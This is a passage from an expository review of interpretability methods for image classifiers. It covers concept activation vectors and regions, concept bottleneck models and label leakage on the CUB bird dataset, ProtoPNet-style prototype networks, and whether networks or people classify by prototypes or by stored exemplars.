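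The density is positive where examples with the concept are more common than examples without it. For stripes, this region can include separate clusters of tigers and zebras.

This is nearly the exemplar formula. With equal numbers of each kind of example, the density is positive exactly when the exemplar rule gives the concept a probability above 0.5, if both use the same measure of similarity. When the sensitivity c is very low, the rule becomes almost linear, and its boundary is perpendicular to m1 − m0.

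Computing the density requires a comparison with every example, so in practice Crabbé and van der Schaar find the region with a support vector classifier. The classifier keeps only some of the examples, mostly those near the boundary, and gives them different weights. It is like an exemplar model that stores only the difficult cases.

However, the researcher supplied these examples, and the network may not have stored anything like them. Two clusters would also fit a concept with two prototypes, one for tiger stripes and one for zebra stripes. If a Concept Activation Region succeeds where a linear probe fails, this shows that one flat boundary is too simple, but not that the network compares images with stored examples.

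Crabbé and van der Schaar compared concept activation regions with linear probes on networks for handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and bird species. For each concept, they trained both methods on 200 examples with the concept and 200 without it, then tested them on 100 new examples. The regions were substantially more accurate, especially in the deepest layers, where there are fewer dimensions and linear separation is harder.

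They also compared TCAV with their own score, TCAR, which is the share of a class's examples that fall inside the concept's region. The table gives each score's correlation with the true share of the class's examples that have the concept, according to human annotations:

| Task | TCAR | TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Bird species | 0.86 | 0.52 |

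Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that TCAR reflects the associations between classes and concepts more faithfully than TCAV does. But the comparison favours TCAR, because the standard is the share of a class's examples that contain the concept, which TCAR estimates directly. TCAV measures whether moving towards the concept would raise the class score. Suppose a layer represents a caption that appears on every picture of a cab, but the caption doesn't affect the network's answer. TCAR would still be close to 1 for the caption, so it can't replace TCAV as a test of what a network uses. Some of TCAV's results do look like errors, though, such as an association between American crows and yellow wings.

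### How stable concept vectors are

A concept vector depends on the random images in its training set. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, warn that the same concept may have a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5, meaning no consistent effect, in the next. They prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the variance of the vector falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images. Their experiments confirm this for images, text, tables and models that combine images with text.

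By contrast, the variance of TCAV scores stayed roughly constant in most settings as N grew. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this mainly to borderline images, whose sensitivity to the concept is close to zero. Suppose 60 of 100 zebra photographs have a clearly positive sensitivity and the other 40 have a true sensitivity of exactly zero. Any tiny error in the vector makes those 40 values slightly positive or negative. Since all of them use the same vector, many can change sign together, and the score could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1. More random images make the errors smaller but don't stop the signs from changing. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging the scores of several independent runs, which makes the variance inversely proportional to the number of runs.

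They also compared ways of computing the vector. The difference of means, m1 − m0, was the most stable for a given amount of computing time, and earlier work had found it about 46 times faster than logistic regression. The difference of means gives the direction of the prototype rule derived above, whereas a support vector machine depends mostly on the examples nearest the boundary. But the methods produced very similar vectors, so the success of the difference of means is not evidence that the network uses prototypes.

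*ConEx* (2026) also builds its vectors from a difference of averages. Its scores for concept quality were lower on vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, than on convolutional networks. *ConEx* attributes the gap to the difficulty of working with patches.

Using more random images does not remove other sources of instability. *ICON decomposition* (2026) reports that the measured importance of a concept can shift substantially with small changes to its examples or with a different dataset, and that adjacent layers often give inconsistent results. The vector can also depend on where in the picture the concept appears. *Explaining Explainability* uses this dependence to test whether a network treats a concept the same way in different positions, by computing vectors for each.

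### What a set of examples leaves open

Even a stable vector may represent the wrong concept. Suppose every basketball in the example images is orange, and a layer has one axis for ball shape and another for orange. If the examples average (1, 1) and the random images average (0.1, 0.1), the difference of means is (0.9, 0.9), which points towards "orange" as much as towards "ball". More examples of the same kind would make this direction more stable, but it still would not represent "basketball".

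Räz argues that, in general, examples give only part of a concept's extension and so leave its intension open. He links this to W. V. O. Quine's argument that reference is indeterminate, as with the plane that a network may treat as a shiny tube. TCAV reduces the problem compared with a fixed list of concepts, because researchers can add as many and as varied examples as they like, but they still have limited control over which meaning the examples convey.

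Kim and colleagues computed a concept activation vector from pictures of CEOs and used it to rank pictures of stripes. The three highest-ranked pictures showed pinstripes, perhaps because CEOs wear suits and ties. The vector apparently included something about clothing, which is not part of what "CEO" means.

Concepts that often occur together cause the same difficulty. According to *ICON decomposition*, a concept's score includes contributions from other concepts correlated with it. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, used concept vectors to explain how a network classified birds. In many cases, even the concepts ranked as most important were absent from the picture. They attribute this partly to the natural correlation between concepts.

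Räz suggests combining methods that are likely to fail for different reasons, a strategy from population biology called robustness analysis. For example, feature visualization generates an image that strongly activates part of a network. If it points to the same concept as TCAV, we can be more confident in that concept. But this might not help with the basketballs. If the network's own training images contained only orange ones, the generated image would probably show an orange ball too, and the two methods would agree without showing which property matters.

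Räz also proposes creating artificial images in which researchers label the intermediate concepts, such as body parts and textures, as well as the classes. This would help with the basketballs, because researchers could make half of them blue and include orange objects of other shapes. If basketballs then average (1, 0.5) and the comparison images average (0, 0.5), the difference is (1, 0), which points only towards ball shape. Distinguishing basketballs from other balls would still require further images. *Explaining Explainability* provides such a dataset, Elements, in which the relationship between concepts and classes is known. Räz expects that finding a principled system of labels for intermediate concepts will be difficult.

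Räz also recommends studying all of a layer's concepts together, since they compete for limited space. Concepts can depend on one another, as colour words do. A language with more colour words divides the range of colours differently, so what one word covers depends on which others exist. Räz acknowledges that few methods exist for studying networks this way.

Some newer work avoids choosing examples by hand. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) uses a separate vision-language model to estimate how well each concept fits each image, then trains a linear model to predict these graded estimates from activations. The vector's meaning then depends on what the vision-language model associates with the concept's words, instead of on hand-picked examples.

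### Boge: stand-ins for concepts

Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, argues that a network may have a functional concept proxy rather than the concept itself. Something is a proxy relative to a set of tasks if it plays the same causal roles as the concept in all of those tasks, but fails to do so in at least one task outside the set. For example, a pattern of activations might let a network sort photographs of dogs correctly, but not help with a new task that depends on the connection between dogs and legs, fur or ears.

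Little is required for something to count as a proxy. Boge accepts that an automatic door with an electric eye presumably has a proxy for "person", though only because engineers built it in. Neural networks, by contrast, can develop proxies on their own.

Boge thinks a system has a concept only if it can combine it with others in systematic ways. A dog seems to do this when it treats another dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat. People can also enrich a concept by connecting it to new ones, as biology students do when they gradually link a vague idea of epigenetics to diabetes or antibiotics. Boge doubts that training a network to minimise one fixed measure of error produces this flexibility. A separate argument appeals to consciousness, but Boge relies mainly on the missing connections between concepts.

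Boge challenges the assumption that a human word fits the feature. This challenge applies whether the proxy works by a definition, a prototype or stored examples. A vector labelled "striped" could predict stripes accurately in one collection of photographs without matching what people mean by the word.

The best reply draws on Freiesleben's point that people learn concepts by degrees. A child may be able to add positive numbers but not negative ones. By Boge's definition, the child would seem to have only a proxy for addition, but we would normally say that the child has partly learned the concept. If so, failures outside familiar tasks don't show that a network lacks a concept altogether. Boge could answer that the child can extend the concept later, whereas a trained network stays the same unless somebody retrains it. But that difference concerns future learning, and it doesn't obviously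 change what each has now.

Freiesleben also thinks that networks probably learn both human concepts and ones that people don't use. If so, a network might make a strange mistake because a non-human concept affects the same answer, even though the human concept is intact. Boge concedes that attributing concepts to networks may become much more defensible once they handle several kinds of input. Many systems now do, including the medical ones that *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* examines.

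This reply makes the difference between a concept and a proxy largely a matter of how many tasks the feature works for, though it doesn't establish that an image classifier has the full concept "striped". Researchers can test how broadly the feature works. They could take a vector trained on tigers and zebras and check whether it also detects stripes on shirts and flags, and whether moving the network's activations along it changes the network's answers about those objects as adding stripes to the pictures would.

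## Recognising bird species from attribute lists and from image patches

Researchers can look for concepts in a network that is already trained, or they can build one whose answers depend on something people can inspect. They have tested two widely used designs of the second kind on the same bird photographs. A concept bottleneck model predicts attributes such as "black wings", then uses them to predict the species. ProtoPNet compares patches of a photograph with patches from its training photographs. The bottleneck model resembles recognition by definition and ProtoPNet resembles recognition by prototype, though each only in part.

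The photographs come from CUB-200-2011, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 species. For each photograph, one crowdworker recorded which of 312 attributes the bird had and how certain they were of each answer. The collection also gives the positions of 15 body parts.

### How a concept bottleneck works

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave one layer of an image classifier exactly one unit per attribute. The network g turns an image x into attribute predictions g(x), and a second part, f, turns these into a species, f(g(x)). No other information about the image reaches f. For the birds, f is a single linear layer, so each species' score is a weighted sum of 112 attribute predictions. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the model:

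- **Independent:** g learns to predict attributes from images, and f learns to predict species from the human attribute labels. The two parts work together only at test time.
- **Sequential:** g learns in the same way, but f then learns from g's predictions.
- **Joint:** both parts learn together, minimising (species error) + λ × (attribute error). For the birds, λ was 0.01.

| Model | Species correct | Attributes correct |
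|---|---|---|
| Independent | 76.0% | 96.6% |
| Sequential | 75.7% | 96.6% |
| Joint | 80.1% | 96.9% |
| Standard network | 82.5% | 90.7% (linear probe) |

The joint model comes within 2.4 points of a standard network. Koh and colleagues also pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, giving each species its own kind of background in training and shuffling the pairings at test time. The standard network then misclassified 62.7% of the birds, compared with 48.2% for the independent and joint models. Koh and colleagues explain this gap by noting that several species share each attribute, so each attribute appears against several backgrounds in training.

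The design's main attraction is that a person can correct a wrongly predicted attribute, such as wing colour, and f will then recalculate the species. Koh and colleagues simulated these corrections using the dataset's labels, correcting related attributes together, such as all the wing colours. Accuracy improved substantially, especially in the independent model, where f had learned from labels of the same kind.

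*A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) tested how many attribute corrections it takes to reduce the bird model's species errors. Correcting 11 of the 28 attribute groups in random order halved the errors. Seven groups were enough to do this when the attributes about which the model was least certain were corrected first. Correcting all 28 groups reduced the error to 0%. This is surprising, since birds of one species vary, photographs hide body parts and crowdworkers make mistakes, and it results from how Koh and colleagues prepared the labels.

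### One list for every bird of a species

According to the appendix of *Concept Bottleneck Models*, the crowdworkers were not bird experts, and some might call a belly red where others called it rufous (reddish-brown). To reduce this noise, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets the label "black wings". They then dropped attributes that fewer than ten species had after the vote, which left 112 of the 312. Every picture of a species therefore has the same attribute list. The appendix acknowledges that the list doesn't fit every picture, because some body parts are out of view and plumage can differ with sex and age.

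*A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* gives the example of black terns. Most pictures of this species show black underparts, but some show white. After the vote, all black terns are labelled "black underparts". The model then tends to predict black underparts for the white-bellied birds too, and this false attribute leads it to the right species. Correcting the attribute to "white" can therefore make the model name the wrong species.

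Hidden body parts cause a related problem. When Koh and colleagues simulated corrections, they set the attributes of hidden parts to zero. If a black tern's wings are out of view, a zero for "black wings" contradicts the attribute list for its species. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* tested this on pictures for which the model had already predicted every attribute correctly. The species error rose to more than seven times its original level, although corrections should have made no difference.

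*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), a study with human participants, used attributes such as "striped chest" to distinguish Le Conte's sparrows from Savannah sparrows. It had to work around these labels by keeping only pictures in which all the relevant body parts were clearly visible.

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, point out that each species' voted list is also unique. In the prepared data, having every attribute on the list and no others is therefore necessary and sufficient for belonging to the species, which is very close to a definition. All members meet it equally, so the labels don't mark any tern as more typical than another. The uniqueness of the lists also explains the 0% error, because someone who corrects every attribute has in effect told the model the species.

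The 112 attributes identify a species perfectly after the vote, but before it they don't amount to a definition. Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the species from the attributes that crowdworkers had recorded for each picture, without the picture itself. The best classifier was right 37.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% for guessing. More accurate records would narrow the gap, since some of it is due to crowdworkers' mistakes. But even a perfect observer could not record the colour of a hidden wing, and would still have to describe some black terns as white underneath.

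The labels are nearly definitional, but the final layer only adds up weighted attributes, as a linear probe does. Suppose the weights for "black tern" are 2 for black underparts, 2 for black wings and 1 for a black bill, and the closest rival species scores 2.5. A bird with all three attributes scores 5, and one with black wings and a black bill but white underparts scores 3. The layer classifies both as black terns, so it does not treat black underparts as necessary.

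A voted list can serve as a prototype. Saralajew and colleagues took the predictions of a concept embedding model, a later design that represents each attribute by a vector of numbers as well as a score, and assigned each picture to the species whose list differed from the predictions by the fewest attributes. This gave the right species for 70.5% of pictures, although the predictions differed from the nearest list by 3.9 attributes on average. If the lists were strict definitions, a picture with even one mismatch to the nearest list would not have matched any species.

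### Leakage

The final layer may also use information that the attribute labels don't contain, which is called leakage. Suppose there are two species, crows and terns, and both have black wings. The label "black wings" is 1 for every bird, so it gives no information about the species. But if the model's score for that attribute is always 0.95 for crows and 0.80 for terns, the final layer can tell them apart perfectly.

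*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) introduced a measure of this, which *CBM-Bench* (2026) also uses. For each attribute:

leakage = max(0, [I(predicted score; species) − I(true label; species)] / H(species))

I is the information one quantity gives about another, and H is the initial uncertainty about the species. In the example, the score gives one bit of information about the species, the label gives none, and the uncertainty is one bit. The leakage is therefore 1, the highest possible value. Rounding both scores to 1 would remove the leakage.

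*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) demonstrated the effect on artificial data whose attributes were unrelated to the classes. The model still classified most items correctly from graded attribute scores, but its accuracy fell to about 50% when the scores were rounded to 0 or 1, which is the result expected from unrelated attributes.

In Koh and colleagues' independent model, f is trained only on zeros and ones, so it can't learn to use small differences between scores as it can in the sequential and joint models. This may be one reason why the joint model is more accurate and why corrections help it less, since correcting a score also removes the extra information it carried.

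Saralajew and colleagues looked for leakage in a joint bottleneck and a concept embedding model. They trained each model once with voted lists and once with the original attributes of each picture. They then tested how well a linear classifier could predict the species from the attribute scores alone, before and after rounding. The table gives the percentage of species correct:

| Model and labels | Model's own answer | From scores | From rounded scores |
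|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, voted lists | 72.6 | 69.0 | 68.5 |
| Bottleneck, each picture's attributes | 58.2 | 57.2 | 52.1 |
| Embedding model, voted lists | 76.9 | 69.7 | 69.5 |
| Embedding model, each picture's attributes | 67.5 | 52.2 | 38.8 |

The embedding model's scores don't account for all of its accuracy. A classifier that used the model's internal vectors recovered nearly all of the rest, so these vectors contain information about the species that the scores lack.

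With voted lists, rounding the bottleneck's scores lowers accuracy by only half a point, so small differences between scores matter little. Yet the model still identifies 68.5% of species from the rounded scores, far more than the 37.5% possible from the crowdworkers' records. The model probably recognises the species, or something close to it, and predicts the attributes from that. The bottleneck predicted 94.8% of the voted attributes correctly, while the crowdworkers' records agreed with the voted lists in only about 82% of cases. This comparison alone isn't conclusive, because many of the disagreements may be crowdworkers' mistakes. Counting only their most certain answers raised the agreement to just 84%, but two people can both be certain and still choose different words for a colour.

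### Predicting the belly from the head

More direct evidence comes from where in the picture the attribute scores originate. Saralajew and colleagues built models that compute each attribute score from a single small patch. With voted lists, the share of species that a classifier could identify from the scores fell sharply:

| What each score can draw on | Attributes correct | Species correct, from scores |
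|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the picture | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| Patch of 33 by 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| Patch of 17 by 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| Patch of 9 by 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Very small patches also cannot show some shapes and patterns, so some of the lost accuracy was legitimate. But replacing the whole picture with 33-pixel patches lowered attribute accuracy by 5 points and species accuracy by 29 points. Much of the information about species must therefore have come from outside the patch that best showed each attribute.

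The 33-pixel model was also used to check whether a score came from the right part of the bird. When the model was trained on voted lists, its highest response was close to the right part for 80% of head attributes but only 18% of body attributes. When it was trained on each picture's own attributes, the figures were 59% and 46%. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that the model trained on voted lists uses the head as a stand-in for other parts. Since all birds of a species have the same voted list, a head that identifies the species also predicts the label for the belly.

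The embedding model shows a similar mismatch. When Saralajew and colleagues blurred the body part that an attribute describes, the attribute's score fell by only 0.034 on a 0-to-1 scale. Blurring a random area lowered it by about half as much. The predicted species nevertheless changed in 19.4% of cases.

A unit labelled "black underparts" may therefore respond to the heads of birds whose species usually has black underparts. Such a unit picks out nearly the right images in the voted data, so its extension is nearly right, but its intension is wrong because it detects heads rather than underparts. High attribute accuracy can't reveal this error, because the voted labels also record what is usual for the species rather than what is visible in the image.

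### Are the lists too rigid?

Leakage is not good evidence of rigidity, if rigidity means giving every bird of a species the same list. In Saralajew and colleagues' results, rounding removed more information when the models had learned from each picture's own attributes than from voted lists, and the embedding model also relied more on its internal vectors. A voted list already identifies the species, so extra information adds less to it.

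Leakage is better evidence that the attributes are too few and too coarse. "Black" or "not black" leaves out the shade, proportion and exact edge of a patch of colour, which a picture can show. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that restricting a model to an incomplete set of attributes can greatly reduce its accuracy, and argues that leakage is not always harmful. Saralajew and colleagues accept this, but want researchers to find out where the additional accuracy comes from before crediting it to the attributes. The shared lists do a different kind of harm, because they misdescribe unusual birds and reward a model for predicting attributes that aren't visible in the image.

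Newer label-free bottlenecks don't use human attribute labels. Instead, a language model lists what to look for in each class, and a model such as CLIP scores how well each item fits an image. Like the lists that Rosch and Mervis collected from students, these lists describe what members of a category are usually like, and some members may lack some of the properties. The scores are also graded, so a white-bellied tern can score low on "black underparts" and still resemble other terns in most respects.

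However, graded scores allow more leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tested for this by replacing each score with one of two averages, depending on whether the picture had the attribute. If accuracy falls, the final layer was using score differences among pictures with the same attribute label. The label-free bottleneck leaked strongly, while the study's own model, which learns how attributes depend on one another, showed no sign of leakage. Label-free scores may also depend little on the part they describe. Saralajew and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sujin Jeon and colleagues in which the scores kept 87–90% of their value after the relevant region was deleted.

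*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) likewise warns that accurately predicted attributes can leak extra information. It proposes training one classifier on the true attributes and another on the predicted ones. If the second classifier is more accurate, the predicted attributes must contain information that the true ones don't.

### How ProtoPNet compares patches

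Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, took a different approach with ProtoPNet. It needs no attribute labels, only the names of the species. The intended explanation, in the example that *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives, is that a bird is a clay-colored sparrow because its head and wing bars look like those of a particular clay-colored sparrow. The model works as follows:

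1. A convolutional network turns the picture into a 7 by 7 grid. Each position holds a vector z that describes one patch.
2. The model compares every z with every prototype p, a vector of the same length. If d is the distance between them and ε is a small constant, their similarity is log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)).
3. For each prototype, the model keeps only the highest similarity found anywhere in the picture.
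4. Each species' score is a weighted sum of these similarities.

With ε = 0.0001, the similarity is 9.2 for an exact match, 4.6 at a squared distance of 0.01, and 0.7 at a squared distance of 1. In one picture of a red-bellied woodpecker, the similarity was 6.499 to a prototype of the head and 4.392 to one of the wing. If both weights are 1, these two together add 10.9 to the score for that species. A good match on the head can offset a poor match on the wing, so no part is necessary.

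Each species has ten prototypes. During the first stage of training, they can be any points in activation space. Training rewards the model if each picture has a patch near at least one prototype of its own species, and if its patches are far from the prototypes of other species. Then comes a step called projection, which replaces each prototype with the closest patch from the training pictures of its species:

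p ← the z nearest to p, among all patches of all training pictures of that species

Finally, the model readjusts the weights. Across six underlying networks, ProtoPNet identified 76.1% to 80.2% of birds correctly, compared with 74.6% to 82.3% for the same networks without prototypes. Combining three ProtoPNets raised the accuracy to 84.8%. Chen and colleagues cropped the pictures to the birds, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those for the bottleneck.

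### Is a ProtoPNet prototype an exemplar?

After projection, a ProtoPNet prototype is a patch of a single training image. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) describes it as the nearest such patch, and Chen and colleagues call the method case-based reasoning. The model therefore stores part of an exemplar rather than a prototype in the psychologist's sense, which need not match any real member of its category.

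ProtoPNet keeps only ten image patches per species, so it does not work as the exemplar account describes, by comparing a new item with every remembered member. CUB-200-2011 has about 30 training pictures per species, which a 7 by 7 grid divides into about 1,470 patches. ProtoPNet keeps its ten because they are close to points that had already proved useful in training.

Suppose a category has members at 0, 1 and 5 on a line, and training places a single prototype at their mean, 2. Projection then moves the prototype to 1, the nearest member. The prototype is now a real member, but ProtoPNet still compares every new item with that one central case. It would give a new item at 5 a low similarity score, whereas the exemplar rule would match the item exactly to the stored member at 5.

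With ten prototypes, ProtoPNet could have separate ones for black and white underparts, which the voted attribute lists rule out. But training requires only that each picture have some patch near some prototype. A picture of a white-bellied tern can meet this requirement with a patch showing its head, so a prototype for white underparts may never develop.

Chen and colleagues also prove that projection can't change a correct answer if it moves the prototypes only slightly and the right species leads by a wide enough margin. The model then classifies the picture as it did when its prototypes were abstract points, so the training patch serves mainly to show people what each point represents. I would therefore say that these prototypes have the content of exemplars but function as prototypes, with several for each species.

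### Do the matched patches look alike to people?

An explanation of the form "this looks like that" is useful only if the model's measure of similarity matches people's. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested this match in both directions in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, using their own judgement of the pictures instead of human participants'.

They first looked for patches that match according to ProtoPNet but not according to people. They started with correctly classified birds and changed each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, which is too little to notice, so that a prototype of a head, for example, would match the bird's stomach better than its head. In a test on 200 pictures, they could move the match for at least one of the five most similar prototypes in 99.5% of pictures with one underlying network and 93.0% with another. Training the models to resist such changes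 lowered these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but reduced the models' accuracy on normal pictures by about 20 points.

To test the other direction, Hoffmann and colleagues saved the training pictures of 100 randomly chosen species as low-quality JPEG files. People can hardly see the difference, but similarity scores for these species dropped sharply when the test pictures were uncompressed. Accuracy was 80–82% when the test pictures were compressed in the same way as the training pictures, and 45–50% when all of them were uncompressed. Compressing random training pictures of all species largely solved the problem.

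Neither test reflects ordinary use. Carefully chosen noise can mislead most neural networks, and the JPEG experiment made compression a real clue to the species. Still, the tests show that a network may match a highlighted pair of patches for a reason that people can't see. The network learns its own measure of similarity, and people can't tell what that measure is by looking at the stored patch.

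### Several patches per prototype

Even without tampering, a single patch doesn't show which of its properties matters. A blue wing with a white bar could stand for the colour, the bar or the shape. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by making each prototype a ball in activation space, with a learned centre and radius. All patches inside the ball have the same similarity to the prototype, and outside it similarity falls with distance from the centre. Training keeps the balls small but encourages each to contain several training patches, which people can then compare. If the patches differ in shape but are all the same shade of blue, the prototype probably represents the colour.

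This design skips projection, so the centre of the ball need not match any real patch. The centre is therefore closer to a psychologist's prototype than a ProtoPNet prototype is, and the training patches only illustrate it. A ball is also a convex region. Ma and colleagues report accuracy similar to that of the original models. Several patches can share more than one property, so the method narrows down the intension but does not determine it.

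Other successors change how the model uses its prototypes. ProtoPool lets several species share a prototype. ProtoTree replaces the weighted sum with a series of yes-or-no questions about which prototypes are present. Each route through the questions is a list of conditions, which brings ProtoTree closer to a definition, but the model still tests each condition by similarity to a training patch.

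Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, compared three designs on the same underlying network. They counted a prototype as active if its similarity was more than a tenth of the highest similarity in the picture:

| Model | Species correct | Prototypes in use | Active per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 70.2% | 2,000 | 1,348 |
| ProtoPool | 67.3% | 205 | 168 |
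| PIPNet | 74.0% | 858 | 68 |

Schlinge and colleagues did not use the original training settings and expected lower accuracy, so the number of active prototypes is more informative than the accuracy. In ProtoPNet, an explanation that shows only the few best matches leaves out over a thousand other active prototypes. Most of these have almost no effect on the score for any given species, because 99.3% of the weights in the final layer are practically zero. That leaves about 14 prototypes per species, which a person could inspect. But if two thirds of all prototypes are active for a typical picture, many of them can't be specific to one part of one species.

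Other measurements support this. ProtoPNet's prototypes were close together in activation space and often responded to the same parts of an image. Schlinge and colleagues infer that they mostly capture general shapes and colours rather than distinct body parts. If so, a patch that shows a woodpecker's head may represent little more than a red, rounded shape.

PIPNet's prototypes were much more distinct. The network is trained to assign two altered versions of the same patch to the same prototype, which makes it less sensitive to changes in colour or brightness. Each prototype is a channel of the network, not a stored patch or average, and people interpret it by looking at the pictures that activate it. Despite the name, a prototype could therefore have any structure that a unit in an ordinary network could have.

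## Whether classifiers represent classes by averages or by remembered examples

ProtoPNet is designed to compare pictures with stored patches. An ordinary image classifier has no part that does this. Its last layer computes one weighted sum of activations per class, and the classifier picks the class with the highest sum. Training could still arrange the activations so that these sums amount to comparing each picture with an average member of every class. It could also make the answer for an unusual picture depend on one similar picture in the training set.

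### Predicting human choices from a network's activations

One approach is to apply the prototype and exemplar formulas to a network's activations and see which better predicts how people classify the same pictures. For *Capturing human categorization of natural images*, Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020) collected 511,400 judgements of 10,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set with ten categories, such as airplane, bird, cat and truck. About 50 people judged each photograph. They usually agreed, but the photographs are only 32 by 32 pixels, and some look as if they could belong to either of two categories. These ambiguous pictures are the most useful for comparing the formulas, because a model has to predict how people's choices divide between the categories.

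Battleday and colleagues took activations from near the end of two classifiers, AlexNet and the more accurate DenseNet. Their prototype models compared each picture with the average of each category, and their exemplar models compared it with all 1,000 pictures in each category. The models also differed in how freely they could reweight the network's activations to fit human choices:

| Model | Weights in the distance formula |
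|---|---|
| Classic prototype | Every activation counts equally |
| Linear prototype | One fitted weight per activation, shared by all categories |
| Quadratic prototype | One fitted weight per activation for each category |
| Exemplar with attention | One fitted weight per activation, shared by all categories |

The linear and quadratic prototype models predicted people's choices about as well as the exemplar models. An earlier version of the paper, *Capturing human categorization of natural images at scale* (Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), claimed that prototype models outperformed exemplar models. Even equal performance was surprising, because exemplar models had usually done better in decades of laboratory experiments.

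Battleday and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of dimensions. Laboratory stimuli usually vary in only a few ways, and experimenters often arrange the categories so that no simple boundary separates them. In simulations with complicated categories and few dimensions, the exemplar model came to outperform the prototype model as the number of training examples grew. With many dimensions and many examples, the two models performed equally well. Extra dimensions give a simple boundary more ways to separate the same items, as the additional unit for "both discs are white" did in the exclusive-or example.

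The comparison was not quite even, because the quadratic prototype model had ten times as many weights to fit as the exemplar model (4,560 with DenseNet, which supplies 456 activations per picture). Battleday and colleagues didn't try an exemplar model with separate weights for each category because it would have taken too much computing. However, the linear prototype model had about as many weights as the exemplar model and also performed comparably.

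A more basic limitation is that the study tested models of people, using the network's activations as a substitute for mental representations that nobody can measure directly. A prototype model that predicts human choices well therefore doesn't show that DenseNet uses prototypes. The linear prototype model is also equivalent to a set of flat boundaries, for the reason given in the discussion of linear probes. Its success shows that flat boundaries are enough to predict most human choices, but not that people compare pictures with averages.

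### Why rigid models did worse

An earlier study, *Modeling Human Categorization of Natural Images Using Deep Feature Representations* (Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, 2017), used 302,778 judgements of about 2,000 pictures of birds and planes. The pictures were difficult because the original collectors had chosen the ones their own models were least certain about. An exemplar model with fitted weights predicted people's choices best, and several flexible prototype models came close. Prototype models with few or no fitted weights did worse than the network's own output probabilities.

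This does not necessarily conflict with the later finding that prototypes do well, because the classic prototype model also did worse than the networks' own outputs in the 2019 version. The most important factor in both studies was whether a model could learn from human choices which activations to emphasise.

A small example shows why this helps. Suppose that one unit measures body shape and another measures the brightness of the background. The average plane is at (0, 0), the average bird is at (2, 6), and a new picture is at (2, 1), so it has the same shape as the average bird. If both units count equally, its squared distance is 4 + 1 = 5 from the plane and 0 + 25 = 25 from the bird, and the rigid model answers "plane". If people mostly ignore the background, fitting might reduce the second unit's weight to 0.1. With the same prototypes, the distances are then 4.1 and 2.5, and the model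 answers "bird".

To test this explanation, Battleday and colleagues collected 71,400 ratings of how similar pairs of pictures looked, then reweighted the activations to match the ratings before using them in the models. This improved the rigid prototype models in the first two of the network's three layers. It made the most flexible models worse, probably because the reweighting had removed dimensions they could have used. The method came from *Adapting Deep Network Features to Capture Psychological Representations* (2016), which found that unadjusted activations account for much of people's similarity judgements but miss some qualitative distinctions.

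A rigid prototype model can fail because the distances are wrong, even if people do compare things with averages. A flexible model can succeed by correcting the distances, so its success is weak evidence of how the categories are structured in the original activations.

### Comparing network scores with typicality ratings

Typicality ratings allow a second comparison with people. Lake, Zaremba and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks Predict Category Typicality Ratings for Images*, found that networks trained only to classify could predict people's ratings from the pixels of a photograph, while simpler features computed from the same images could not. They measured typicality by how strongly the network responded to the correct category. They suggest that typicality may emerge as a by-product of learning to classify.

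*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) shows how this could happen in a network simple enough to analyse exactly. The network learns the properties of a set of items. Training gives its internal space an axis for each major distinction among them, and an item's typicality is its position along the relevant axis. The positions come from a singular value decomposition, which finds the strongest patterns in a table of items and properties. Suppose the table contains three birds:

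| Item | Flies | Sings | Has feathers | Position on the main axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| Gull | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.59 |
| Penguin | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |

The robin ranks first because it has the properties that the other birds share, much like Rosch and Mervis's most typical items. Nobody specified which bird was typical, and the network stores neither an average bird nor individual examples. A network can therefore show a typicality gradient without comparing its inputs with an average or with stored examples.

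Later studies found that agreement with people varies greatly with the measure. *The challenge of representation learning* (Günther, Marelli and Petilli, 2023) compared people's ratings of 7,500 pairings of an image with a category name to how close each image's activations were to the average for its category, in every layer of a wide range of networks. The best layer had a rank correlation of 0.400 with the ratings. More accurate classifiers did no better on a broader set of tests that also included similarity and reaction times. Günther and colleagues speculate that learning to distinguish very similar classes, such as two kinds of salamander, makes networks emphasise details over general appearance.

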